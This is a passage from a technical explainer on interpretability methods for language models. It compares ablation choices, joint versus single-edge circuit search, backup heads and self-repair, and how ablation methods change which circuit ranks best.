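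For example, the feature could add the first three numbers, subtract 2, and write the result in all three places if it is positive. On the repeated input, this gives the correct output of 3 − 2 = 1 in each place. If the first number is 0.5 instead, the true output is 0.5, 1, 1, but the feature produces 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. Each output in the original network depends only on its own input, while this feature makes each output depend on all three inputs. Because the two mechanisms agree on the repeated input, the difference only shows when the input changes.

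Olah therefore also trained the transcoder to match the network's derivatives, meaning how each output responds to small changes in each input. This removed the memorised feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. He called the work very preliminary and noted that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its derivatives.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a related failure in transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. Using a small logical network with a known mechanism, it finds that such transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps.

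Bushnaq and colleagues found something similar in a language model. They replaced all four of its MLPs with transcoders, which they trained either on the original model's activations or on activations that earlier transcoders had altered. The best transcoders of each kind raised the model's loss by 0.18 and 0.32 when tested under the conditions they were trained in. When each kind was tested under the other's conditions, the loss rose by between 1.6 and 3.5. The transcoders trained on altered activations had apparently learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLPs.

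### Varying what the test ablates

Changing the input can expose a wrong mechanism, and so can changing which parts of the complement remain active. A researcher on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple parts, proposed this in a comment under Drori's post. The test works as follows:

1. Choose the nodes to keep, and leave them running normally throughout.
2. Choose a subset of the remaining nodes to ablate, either at random or with an adversary, an optimisation algorithm that looks for the most damaging subset.
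3. Run the model and compare its output with the original.
4. Repeat with other subsets, and accept the circuit only if the output holds up each time.

With P and Q outside the circuit, a random draw ablates exactly one of them half the time, and the margin becomes −3 or 7. A worst-case search would ablate only P, which produces the wrong answer. The circuit can pass only if it includes both components. Researchers need to score each run separately, because the average margin over the four possible subsets is (2 + 2 − 3 + 7) / 4 = 2, the same as the full model's margin.

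This differs from causal scrubbing, which varies the donor prompts but still replaces every activation that the hypothesis calls unimportant. The commenter added that the new test removes the need to freeze layer normalisation. This is likely because many of the subsets leave much of the complement unablated, so a circuit can't rely on a shrunken residual stream.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use a random version that also allows partial ablation. They divide each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. A small trained network estimates how important each subcomponent is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

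mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the estimated importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0, which removes the subcomponent, to 1, which leaves it unchanged. The usual test corresponds to setting every r to 0, and the full model to setting every r to 1. The stricter requirement is that the output stay the same for every combination of values in between.

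Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importance estimates together so that the masked model matches the original with as few important subcomponents as possible. In the 2025 paper, the researchers tested this method only on toy models with known mechanisms, which it recovered. When they moved to language models, they found that random masks were not enough, because an adversary could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the output worse than random guessing.

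The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary, which adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to increase the error. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 of them matter at any one token. They say that working with weights avoids having to choose a replacement activation. But removing a subcomponent still sets its contribution to zero, so the method resembles zero ablation at a finer scale.

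They require every combination to work because researchers want to combine explanations of different prompts. If one set of subcomponents explains the first prompt and another set explains the second, a joint explanation contains both, so the second set stays running while the model processes the first prompt. The usual test never checks whether this changes the output, because it ablates the second set completely.

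If we only tested ablating all the other subcomponents at once, one could invent a separate subcomponent for each prompt that produces the right output on that prompt. This would reproduce the model perfectly on those prompts, but it would be a lookup table. Ablating random or worst-case subsets rules out this explanation because the subcomponents left active interfere with one another.

### Six subcomponents or 150

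Bushnaq and colleagues compared the tests on the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the subcomponents responsible, once while ablating everything outside the set and once with random and adversarial masks. The first search kept 6 subcomponents and the second kept 150. These are the probabilities of "her" with each set:

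| What happens to the other subcomponents | 6 kept | 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full ablation of all of them | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Ablation by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| The most damaging combination found | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents form two plausible pathways. One carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. These pathways match the strongest parts of the two main pathways in the larger set almost exactly. The six subcomponents even give the right answer for "The lady lost her crown" when the others are fully ablated. The small set therefore captures a real part of the model's computation, but it leaves out the parts that keep the rest of the model from predicting other words.

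Random ablation didn't reveal that the six subcomponents fail against the adversary. They did better under random ablation than under full ablation, because random masks leave unimportant subcomponents half active on average. Searching with random masks instead gave a set of 14 subcomponents, which also fell below 0.0005 against the adversary. Random ablation tests more combinations than full ablation, but it isn't necessarily harder to pass.

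Without an adversary, both sets also gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did, partly because the searches rewarded a high probability for the right word rather than a match with the full model's probabilities. Under adversarial masking, even the larger set gave "her" a probability below the full model's 0.586, so it is incomplete too.

The clearest evidence that the adversary finds real dependencies comes from another example, in which the model must close the bracket in "< u , v". In the full model, ablating the output subcomponents of the first of the three attention layers involved, at the token "v", lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing those subcomponents from the circuit found with adversarial masks has nearly the same effect, lowering the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masking. When everything outside the circuit is fully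 ablated instead, the same removal leaves the probability at about 1. The usual test would therefore suggest that this attention layer is unnecessary, although the full model needs it.

### How strong the adversary should be

An adversary free to ablate any subset would reject good circuits as well as bad ones. Many researchers think neural networks store more circuits than they have neurons, with each circuit spread over several neurons that it shares with others. The circuits not in use still add a little interference to the output. This is normally harmless because the contributions mostly cancel, but an adversary can ablate just the ones that shift the output in one direction, so the rest no longer cancel.

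Suppose the circuit's margin is 3 and 100 components outside it each contribute 0.1, half positively and half negatively. Ablating all or none of them leaves the margin at 3. Ablating each with probability one half typically shifts it by about 0.5. An adversary can ablate only the 50 positive ones, which lowers the margin by 5 and makes the answer wrong. To pass this worst-case test, the circuit would have to include components that hardly matter individually and that nobody would normally ablate in that combination.

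Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of prompts when they evaluate a decomposition. If the interference is random, the 50 components that were positive on one prompt will have mixed signs on the next, and removing them will again shift the margin by only about 0.5. But P and Q have the same large effects on every prompt, so the adversary can still reveal that they were left out. Olah similarly thinks a transcoder shouldn't match derivatives perfectly, because some of them reflect interference between features.

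The restriction doesn't help when a circuit concerns only one prompt, as the princess circuit does, because there are no other prompts to share the choice with. The researchers who studied it argue that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since the search would otherwise have removed them. But the search might also keep a subcomponent only because it stops the adversary from exploiting interference. The bracket example shows that the adversary can find important parts, but it doesn't show that everything the adversary forces into a circuit is important.

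The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. For the full decomposition, the KL divergence from the original model rose steeply with the number of optimisation steps:

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

The decomposition is somewhat robust after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation but not at all robust after 160. Passing the test therefore means only that an adversary of a certain strength failed to find a damaging combination. A better optimiser might find one in fewer steps.

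The test also requires more computation. Checking every combination is impossible, since even 100 components that are either on or off have about 10^30 combinations. The adversary uses gradients to search instead, but each step requires running the model again and computing the gradient. During training, the researchers reduce this work by carrying the adversary's choices over from one batch to the next and updating them three times per batch. Larger circuits also take more effort to understand, and the researchers did not try to interpret all 150 subcomponents of the princess circuit.

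Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be to ablation. They suggest starting from the ablations someone might realistically perform, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology without affecting its other abilities. The decomposition would then need to withstand those ablations on the inputs that matter, but not every combination an adversary could construct. They accept that leaving out the inactive circuits makes an explanation slightly unfaithful, and consider this worthwhile if the explanation becomes much shorter and fails only in very rare cases.

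## Testing parts one at a time or together

A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, but many methods for finding circuits test each part separately. The results can differ because the effect of removing one part may depend on which others are still intact.

Researchers can ablate each part alone while the rest of the model runs normally, or measure only a part's immediate effect on the next component. Both methods save a lot of computation, but critics argue that they miss important parts of the mechanism.

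### How four methods choose edges

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, tries edges one by one, but not in the intact model. Write M for the full model, H for the graph that remains so far, and H′ for H without the edge under test. ACDC deletes the edge permanently if

KL(M, H′) − KL(M, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Deleted edges stay ablated in every later test, so ACDC judges each edge in a model that it has already partly ablated. It never reconsiders a deletion, and in one experiment the order in which it tried the edges changed the result.

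The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but hardly limits the total. With a threshold of 0.001, 30,000 deletions could in principle add up to a divergence of almost 30. For comparison, guessing at random between the two names in IOI gives a divergence of 0.69.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effect of every edge without ablating any. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the score of an edge from component u to component v as

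score = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇L(v)

Here z(u) and z′(u) are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇L(v) is the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in v's input. The score is the change in u's output multiplied by this gradient. One corrupted run, one clean run and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The researcher then builds a circuit from the edges with the largest absolute scores.

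EAP measures the slope on the clean prompt, so it can miss an edge if the loss is flat there but rises further away. Hanna and colleagues therefore developed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages the slope over m points between the corrupted and clean prompts:

score = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) × Σ ∇L(v), measured at corrupted + (k/m) × (clean − corrupted) for k = 1, …, m

EAP-IG gives each edge its own score, using five blends of the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts. Because the whole prompts are blended, the other components also receive partly corrupted input, so the score doesn't measure the edge's effect in an otherwise intact model.

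Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) present in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, optimises all the edges jointly. Each edge from j to i has a mask w between 0 and 1, and component i receives

w × (j's output in the current run) + (1 − w) × (j's output on the corrupted prompt)

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to bring the output close to the full model's, while a penalty reduces the number of edges. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The gradient for one mask depends on the current values of the others, so the search can drop an edge that another edge makes redundant.

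### How faithful the resulting circuits are

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three of these methods on IOI sentences from 30 templates. Each circuit kept 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, with activations from corrupted prompts on the rest. These are the results when each method used 200 examples to choose its edges:

| Method | How it judges an edge | KL divergence from the full model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
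| ACDC | Ablates it in a partly pruned model | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | Estimates its effect in the intact model | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | Optimises it together with all the others | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Only Edge Pruning had a divergence below 0.69, the value for guessing randomly between the names. With 100,000 examples its divergence fell to 0.20, while EAP's was 3.78, so EAP's problem was not a lack of data. On easier tasks, such as IOI with a single template, the three methods performed more similarly, especially for larger circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that judging edges separately may be a good enough approximation when the task is simple.

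This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging edges together, because Edge Pruning directly minimises the divergence used to score it, and EAP, which judges edges separately, also approximates their effects. Hanna and colleagues also ablated each edge of GPT-2 small on its own and built circuits from the exact effects. On IOI, these circuits quickly reached a normalised faithfulness above 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. Much of EAP's poor performance on this task may therefore come from the approximation.

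EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of their edges carried no clean information because they led out of heads that received no clean input. When the researchers removed these disconnected edges, the circuits with 100 and 200 edges had none left. EAP-IG and exact ablation avoided this problem by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the rest of the circuit needed.

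In another task, the model had to name a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". A version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, and the circuits built from exact single-edge effects did worse. Choosing edges by their exact individual effects is therefore not always the best way to find edges that work well together. But Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well because it left out heads that work against the right answer.

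### Backups and jointly needed parts

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes interactions between parts as logic gates. Two parts form an OR gate if either is enough for the component that receives their output, and an AND gate if that component needs both. In an ADDER gate, the two contributions add up.

Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when the two parts are clean and 0 when they are corrupted. The output is then x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for the OR gate, x₁x₂ for the AND gate and x₁ + x₂ for the ADDER gate. The table shows how it changes in each test:

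| Test | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate one part in the intact model | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Ablate both parts in the intact model | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Restore one part in the corrupted model | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Restore both parts in the corrupted model | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |

Ablating parts one at a time misses those that act as inputs to an OR gate, because either input is enough to produce the output, and restoring parts one at a time misses the inputs to an AND gate, because both are needed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these limitations for noising and denoising.

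The search methods fail on the OR gate in different ways when they ablate from the intact model:

- EAP finds neither part. The slope for the first part is 1 − x₂, which is 0 when the second part is clean.
- ACDC finds one. It deletes the first edge it tries because nothing changes, and then has to keep the other. The order of testing decides which one survives.
- Edge Pruning also tends to keep one, because the penalty on edges favours dropping the spare.
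- EAP-IG can find both. If the two activations move in a straight line from corrupted to clean, the slopes at its five points are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.4 for each part.

A search that optimises edges jointly can therefore still miss backups, since one of the two is enough for perfect faithfulness. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness includes every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best completeness instead includes every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate.

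To fix this, they search in both directions and compare the results. An edge that matters only when ablated from the intact model belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters in both tests belongs to an ADDER gate. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER edges will appear in only one of them and be misclassified.

Testing parts one at a time can miss a mechanism, even if each part is both ablated in a normal run and restored in a corrupted one. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three parts. Ablating one leaves two, so nothing changes, and restoring one isn't enough to bring the behaviour back. Both tests therefore miss all three parts. Testing pairs would reveal them, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges.

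### Self-repair

Backups in a real model may do little until another component fails. In self-repair, later components make up for an ablated one, so its measured effect is too small. For example, besides the three main name mover heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues identified eight backup name movers, which become more active when the main ones are ablated.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these backups compensate in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating all three main name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Testing heads one at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate for the loss of main heads and contribute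 less while the main heads are intact.

The method that gives the paper its name looks for backups by testing each head twice:

1. Choose a primary set of heads, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate each remaining head in the intact model and measure the effect on the output.
3. Ablate the whole primary set, then ablate each remaining head as well and measure the additional effect.
4. Subtract the first effect from the second, and rank the heads by the difference.

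The effect in steps 2 and 3 is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. In the OR gate, a part's effect rises from 0 to 1 when the other part is removed, for a score of +1. In the AND gate it falls from 1 to 0, for a score of −1, and in the ADDER gate it doesn't change. A high score therefore means that a part becomes important when the primary set fails.

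Gong and colleagues checked whether the ranking put the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. They repeated the test with four replacement values:

| Replacement value | Each head ablated alone | Conditional co-ablation |
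|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Activation from another prompt or position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with the usual mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

What else the researchers had ablated mattered more for finding these backup heads than which replacement values they inserted. Testing heads conditionally, with other parts already ablated, improved the score by at least 0.22 for every type of replacement. Changing the replacement moved the single-ablation score by at most 0.15 and the conditional score by at most 0.033.

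Each head's effect must be compared with and without the name movers. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 0.758 with zero ablation, because heads that had always been important also ranked highly. The choice of primary set also matters, since ablating other trios of heads that did similar damage gave an average of only 0.40.

The researchers also checked whether the highly ranked heads do the repair. They ablated the name movers and froze the top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. Freezing them lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for freezing eight random heads. When the researchers added the top eight to an incomplete circuit, the gap between the circuit's and the full model's responses to losing the name movers fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

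These results leave open whether researchers can find backups without ablating the primary set. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head if one knows only each head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. But they also scored 0.93 without ablation by ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers. The proof doesn't cover this measure because it compares heads with one another. However, the heads it chose matched the known backups' causal role less closely.

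Only four of the top eight heads in the conditional ranking are known backups. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests of four mechanisms, the score agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researcher also has to know the primary set in advance, so the method extends a circuit that someone has already partly found.

### Effects on the next component

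Another shortcut is to judge a part by its immediate effect on the next component. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used it to trace the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For each important head, they looked for the earlier heads that contributed most to its attention score, the number that determines how strongly it attends to a token. To reduce noise, they counted only the part of each contribution that lies in the few directions the later head was using. This part, which they call the signal, typically spans fewer than 20 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

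They then tested whether these connections affect the model's answer. A global intervention changes the signal in the earlier head's output, so every later component can receive the change. A local intervention changes the signal only at the input of one later head. In both cases, the researchers either subtracted the signal or added a second copy, and measured the margin between the two names.

Subtracting the signal lowered the margin for almost all the connections they tested, and adding a copy raised it. Connections with higher strength ratings in the trace generally had larger effects, so the immediate effect on the next head was a useful guide to the effect on the answer. But for some connections into one name mover, local ablation lowered the head's attention score as expected, yet the model's margin improved. A test that measured only the attention score would have counted those connections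 as helping with the task.

Neither local nor global interventions consistently had the larger effect. Franco and Crovella suggest that global effects are sometimes smaller because components in between alter the signal, and sometimes larger because several paths share it. In one experiment, they removed the signals that two first-layer heads sent to all the later heads in the trace. Global removal hurt performance considerably, and removing both heads' signals hurt it more than removing either head's alone. Local removal hurt it less, which they take as a sign of redundant paths.

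A global intervention can't show which connection carried an important signal, while a local one misses the signal's effects elsewhere. The two interventions change different things, so this difference remains even when both are measured by their effect on the final answer. Researchers face the same issue when choosing between node and edge ablation.

Immediate effects also don't necessarily combine along a path. Head A may change head B, and B may change head C, without A affecting C, if C doesn't use the part of B's output that A changed. *Skill Path*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Yang and colleagues, criticises ablating single nodes or edges for losing such dependencies and analyses whole chains of components instead. But it takes these chains from circuits that ACDC has already pruned, so it can't recover a chain if ACDC deleted one of its edges.

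### The defence of single tests

Testing parts one at a time takes much less compute than testing all their combinations, because the number of combinations doubles with each additional edge. Exact ablation of every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs for each batch of prompts, and EAP reduces this to a few passes. Edge Pruning searches over edges jointly without trying every combination, but it still takes a lot of compute for large models. Bhaskar and colleagues needed 32 high-end GPUs to apply it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges.

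Testing one part at a time also keeps the model close to normal operation. In Franco and Crovella's local interventions, the altered vector generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with the original (1 means the same direction), and its length typically changed by less than 1%. They removed only a small part of one head's output, so ablating a whole head would disturb the model more. Testing the faithfulness of the circuits Bhaskar and colleagues compared, however, means replacing the activations on more than 96% of the edges at once. Ablating a single part also avoids the risk that errors from several ablated parts cancel out.

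Keeping the model near its usual state helps a researcher measure what a part currently contributes, but not what it would contribute if another part failed. Backups are therefore hardest to detect when the rest of the model is working normally.

The best argument for single tests is that they show how the output would change if one part failed and everything else kept running. If the part has a perfect backup, the test correctly shows no change. An engineer who wants to remove one head from a model needs this information. But the result doesn't mean that the part has no role, or that one can remove every part with a small effect at the same time. Joint tests are also limited, because a low score for a circuit doesn't show which of the missing parts caused the problem.

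### What would settle the matter

The dispute depends largely on how often the effects of different parts add up. Write E(u) and E(v) for the effects of ablating u and v separately, and E(u, v) for the effect of ablating both. Their interaction is

I(u, v) = E(u, v) − E(u) − E(v)

The interaction is +1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. If interactions are usually close to zero, including those among larger groups, single tests predict joint effects well and there is little reason to test parts together. Franco and Crovella found that effects were often additive for connections on parallel paths, but often not for connections along the same path. Effects are clearly not additive for the IOI backups.

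Researchers could measure this in several trained models by ablating random groups of edges and comparing each group's joint effect with the sum of its edges' separate effects. The groups would need to range from pairs up to the size of a typical complement, because small interactions can add up. In the IOI case, pairs contained most of the useful information. A version of the conditional score that used only interactions between a candidate and one name mover at a time reached 0.927, close to the full method's 0.941. If this holds elsewhere, researchers could find many backups without testing larger combinations. They should also repeat the measurement with different replacement values, since two parts may back each other up under one replacement but not another.

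A second useful experiment would compare search methods that differ only in whether they judge edges separately or jointly. The methods would need to use the same loss, replacement values and number of edges, and compute effects exactly instead of approximating them. The researchers would then test the resulting circuits on new prompts for both faithfulness and completeness.

Testing the methods on models with known backups would show which method recovers the right parts. Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer containing the three kinds of gate, and the search methods behaved as their analysis predicted. This confirms how the methods fail, but measuring how often they fail in practice requires trained language models.

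## Whether the ablation changes which circuit looks best

For a researcher comparing circuits, the choice of ablation method matters mainly if it changes how the circuits rank. If changing the method raised or lowered every circuit's score in the same way, the same circuit would still score best.

The invented model with margin a·g + d can show both outcomes. As before, g is always 3 and the full margin is 7, while a = 2 and d = +1 average 0 and change sign on the donor prompt. Each circuit below keeps two of the three parts, and the table gives the logit difference recovered:

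| Parts kept | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and g | 86% | 86% | 71% |
| a and d | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| g and d | 14% | 14% | −71% |

Switching from mean ablation to resampling lowers the score of the circuit with g and d from 14% to −71%, but that circuit was already last. Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation changes the ranking. Under zero ablation, the circuit with a and g is far ahead because it includes the amplifier, g. Under mean ablation or resampling, the circuit with a and d overtakes it because the replacement value supplies the amplification that this circuit leaves out. Subtracting a baseline can't undo this change, since all circuits share the same baseline under any one method.

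The ablation method can also affect how large a circuit needs to be. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits needed more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to keep performing well. A fair test of whether the ablation method changes how circuits rank therefore has to compare circuits of the same size.

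### Altered copies of known circuits

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test. They removed random edges from a known circuit and added the same number from outside it. They replaced between one edge and 75% of the circuit's edges, and made 30 random versions at each level. For IOI, where the published circuit has 963 edges in their graph, this gave 180 altered circuits and 16,110 pairs to compare.

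Four of the starting circuits came from earlier studies of trained models on IOI, completing year ranges, completing docstrings, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The acronym circuit consists of eight whole heads, so the researchers swapped heads instead of edges for that task. Ten more circuits came from InterpBench, a collection of small, partly artificial transformers with known mechanisms.

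Geng and colleagues measured each circuit in two ways. The first measure is the faithfulness score that a researcher would use to choose between circuits:

score = −(average KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's)

They computed the first measure on 100 prompts under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. The second measure, used as the yardstick and called the agreement rate here, is the share of runs on 100 other prompts in which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, even when that answer is wrong. These runs always use resampling, with three donors per prompt. For the year task, the yardstick is instead how often the circuit names a year later than the starting one, which measures success at the task rather than similarity to the model.

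A score misranks a pair of circuits if it is higher for the circuit with the lower agreement rate. A score unrelated to the agreement rate would misrank about half of all pairs.

### How often the order changes

These are the misranking rates for the four circuits from trained models, both for pairs of altered circuits and for comparisons between an altered circuit and the published one:

| Task | Compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
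|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Two altered circuits | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| IOI | Altered and published | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Year ranges | Two altered circuits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Year ranges | Altered and published | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Docstring | Two altered circuits | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Docstring | Altered and published | 8.7% | 14.0% | 29.3% |
| Acronym | Two altered circuits | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
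| Acronym | Altered and published | 5.8% | 15.8% | 5.8% |

On the year task, using zero-ablation scores to choose the better of two altered circuits was about as accurate as guessing at random. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse by the yardstick.

The IOI errors under mean ablation follow a different pattern, in which moderately damaged circuits usually score above the published one but badly damaged circuits do not. After one edge was replaced, only 2 of 30 altered circuits wrongly scored higher. With 48 edges replaced, 25 of 30 did, and with half the edges replaced, none did. The circuits with 48 replacements agreed with the model on 94.7% of runs on average, compared with 99.0% for the published circuit.

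On the year task, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs and resampling misranked 4.4% of the same pairs. Even if zero ablation also misranked every pair that resampling did, the two methods must order the circuits differently in at least 49% of pairs. This minimum holds even if the yardstick is wrong about which circuit in a pair is better, because the two methods still disagree whenever only one of them matches the yardstick.

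The same subtraction gives minimum disagreements with resampling for the other cases:

| Task | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 19% | 13% |
| Year ranges | 2% | 49% |
| Docstring | 7% | 13% |
| Acronym | 12% | 26% |

In trained models, the ablation method changes which circuit looks better, not only how good each one looks. The size of this effect varies with the task. Mean ablation and resampling may rank nearly every pair of circuits the same way on year ranges, but on IOI they rank at least one pair in five or six differently.

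### The same runs with a different metric

The IOI result seems to favour zero ablation over the mean when the published circuit is one of the two compared. That conclusion depends on the metric. Geng and colleagues also scored the same runs by logit difference, where a larger margin always counts as better. These are the numbers of altered IOI circuits, out of 180, that were misranked against the published one:

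| Metric | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 8 | 61 | 7 |
| Logit difference | 4 | 9 | 142 |

Mean ablation looks unreliable and zero ablation looks safe when measured by KL divergence, but the reverse is true for logit difference. The two metrics respond to different kinds of damage. If a circuit stops predicting a name but still gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, its KL divergence gets worse while its logit difference may not.

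The results are more consistent across pairs of altered circuits from all fourteen tasks. With KL divergence, resampling, mean and zero ablation misranked 3.7%, 8.3% and 33.0% of pairs. With the logit difference, they misranked 6.1%, 7.8% and 18.6%. Zero ablation differed most from the yardstick with both metrics, but these averages don't predict the result on a particular task.

### Circuits from search algorithms

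Random alterations produce many circuits that no researcher would propose. Geng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with circuits from four search methods: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. They ran each method 30 times per task, cut every resulting circuit to the size of the known circuit, and compared each one only with others from the same method.

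On the four tasks in trained models, the misranking rates under resampling were 13.2% for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. These are much higher than for the altered circuits, but the mistakes were smaller. The table pools the four tasks and shows how many pairs were misranked at all, and how many were misranked with a loss of at least five percentage points on the yardstick:

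| Circuits | Ablation for the score | Misranked | Misranked with a loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Resampling | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Altered | Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| Altered | Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| From search | Resampling | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| From search | Mean | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| From search | Zero | 41.2% | 9.5% |

Under resampling, serious mistakes are equally rare in both groups. The overall misranking rate rises because a search method tends to return circuits of similar quality, and close pairs are easy to misrank. The EAP-IG circuits, for example, had the highest misranking rate, but they matched the model 98% of the time on average on IOI and succeeded 99.7% of the time on year ranges.

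Many of these close pairs may not differ meaningfully. The median misranked pair under resampling differed by 0.67 points, which is two of the 300 test runs in a task with one answer per prompt (100 prompts with three donors each). A new set of test prompts could easily reverse such a difference, so the range of 13.2% to 24.4% overstates how often a researcher would pick a noticeably worse circuit.

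### Resampling as the yardstick

Geng and colleagues interpret misranking as a failure of the faithfulness score. However, they also use resampling to measure agreement, which weakens this interpretation. The resampling score has an advantage over the others because it tests circuits under the same conditions as the agreement measure.

In the invented model, a standard based on resampling would rate the circuit with a and d as better, so zero ablation would count as wrong for ranking the circuit with a and g first. Under a standard based on zero ablation, resampling would count as wrong instead. Each score correctly measures how the circuits perform under its own replacement. Some of the 53.4% on the year task must be disagreement of this kind, and the misranking rate alone can't separate it from real mistakes about the model.

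The errors under resampling partly answer the objection. The score and the yardstick use the same replacement method there, yet 4.4% to 7.8% of the altered pairs are still misranked, so misranking doesn't require two ablation methods. But the score and the yardstick use different prompts, and one compares whole probability distributions while the other compares only answers. A small shift in probability can change the answer when two options are nearly tied, while a large shift elsewhere may leave it unchanged. These differences can explain a few percent of errors without any fault in the ablation. The resampling error rates also show roughly how much misranking to expect when the replacement method is the same, and the rates for zero ablation are far higher.

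The models with known mechanisms offer better evidence against zero ablation, because it often scored a worse circuit above the known one. Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions 1,769 times. An altered circuit with a lower agreement rate scored above the known one in 2.8% of comparisons under resampling, 4.7% under mean ablation and 30.5% under zero ablation. In one model, 71.7% of the altered circuits did so under zero ablation, with agreement rates 61 points lower on average, and none did under mean ablation.

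Even here, a known circuit may be complete only for some replacement values. In the Tracr models, for example, zero ablation required an edge that resampling did not. The altered circuits might include something that the known circuit lacks but needs when the rest of the model is set to zero. The result shows that zero ablation is a poor guide to the mechanism as InterpBench defines it.

### Context distortion

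Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. When a researcher replaces everything outside a circuit, the components inside it compute on different inputs than they do in the full model. Two circuits may respond differently to these inputs, so one may score higher because the replacements disrupt it less, not because it is closer to what the model normally does.

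To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results and put back some of the original signals:

1. Run the full model on a prompt and save the signal on every connection.
2. Choose some of the components and, for the connections into them that a circuit leaves out, use the saved signals in place of the replacements.
3. Keep everything else the same, including both circuits and the remaining replacements.
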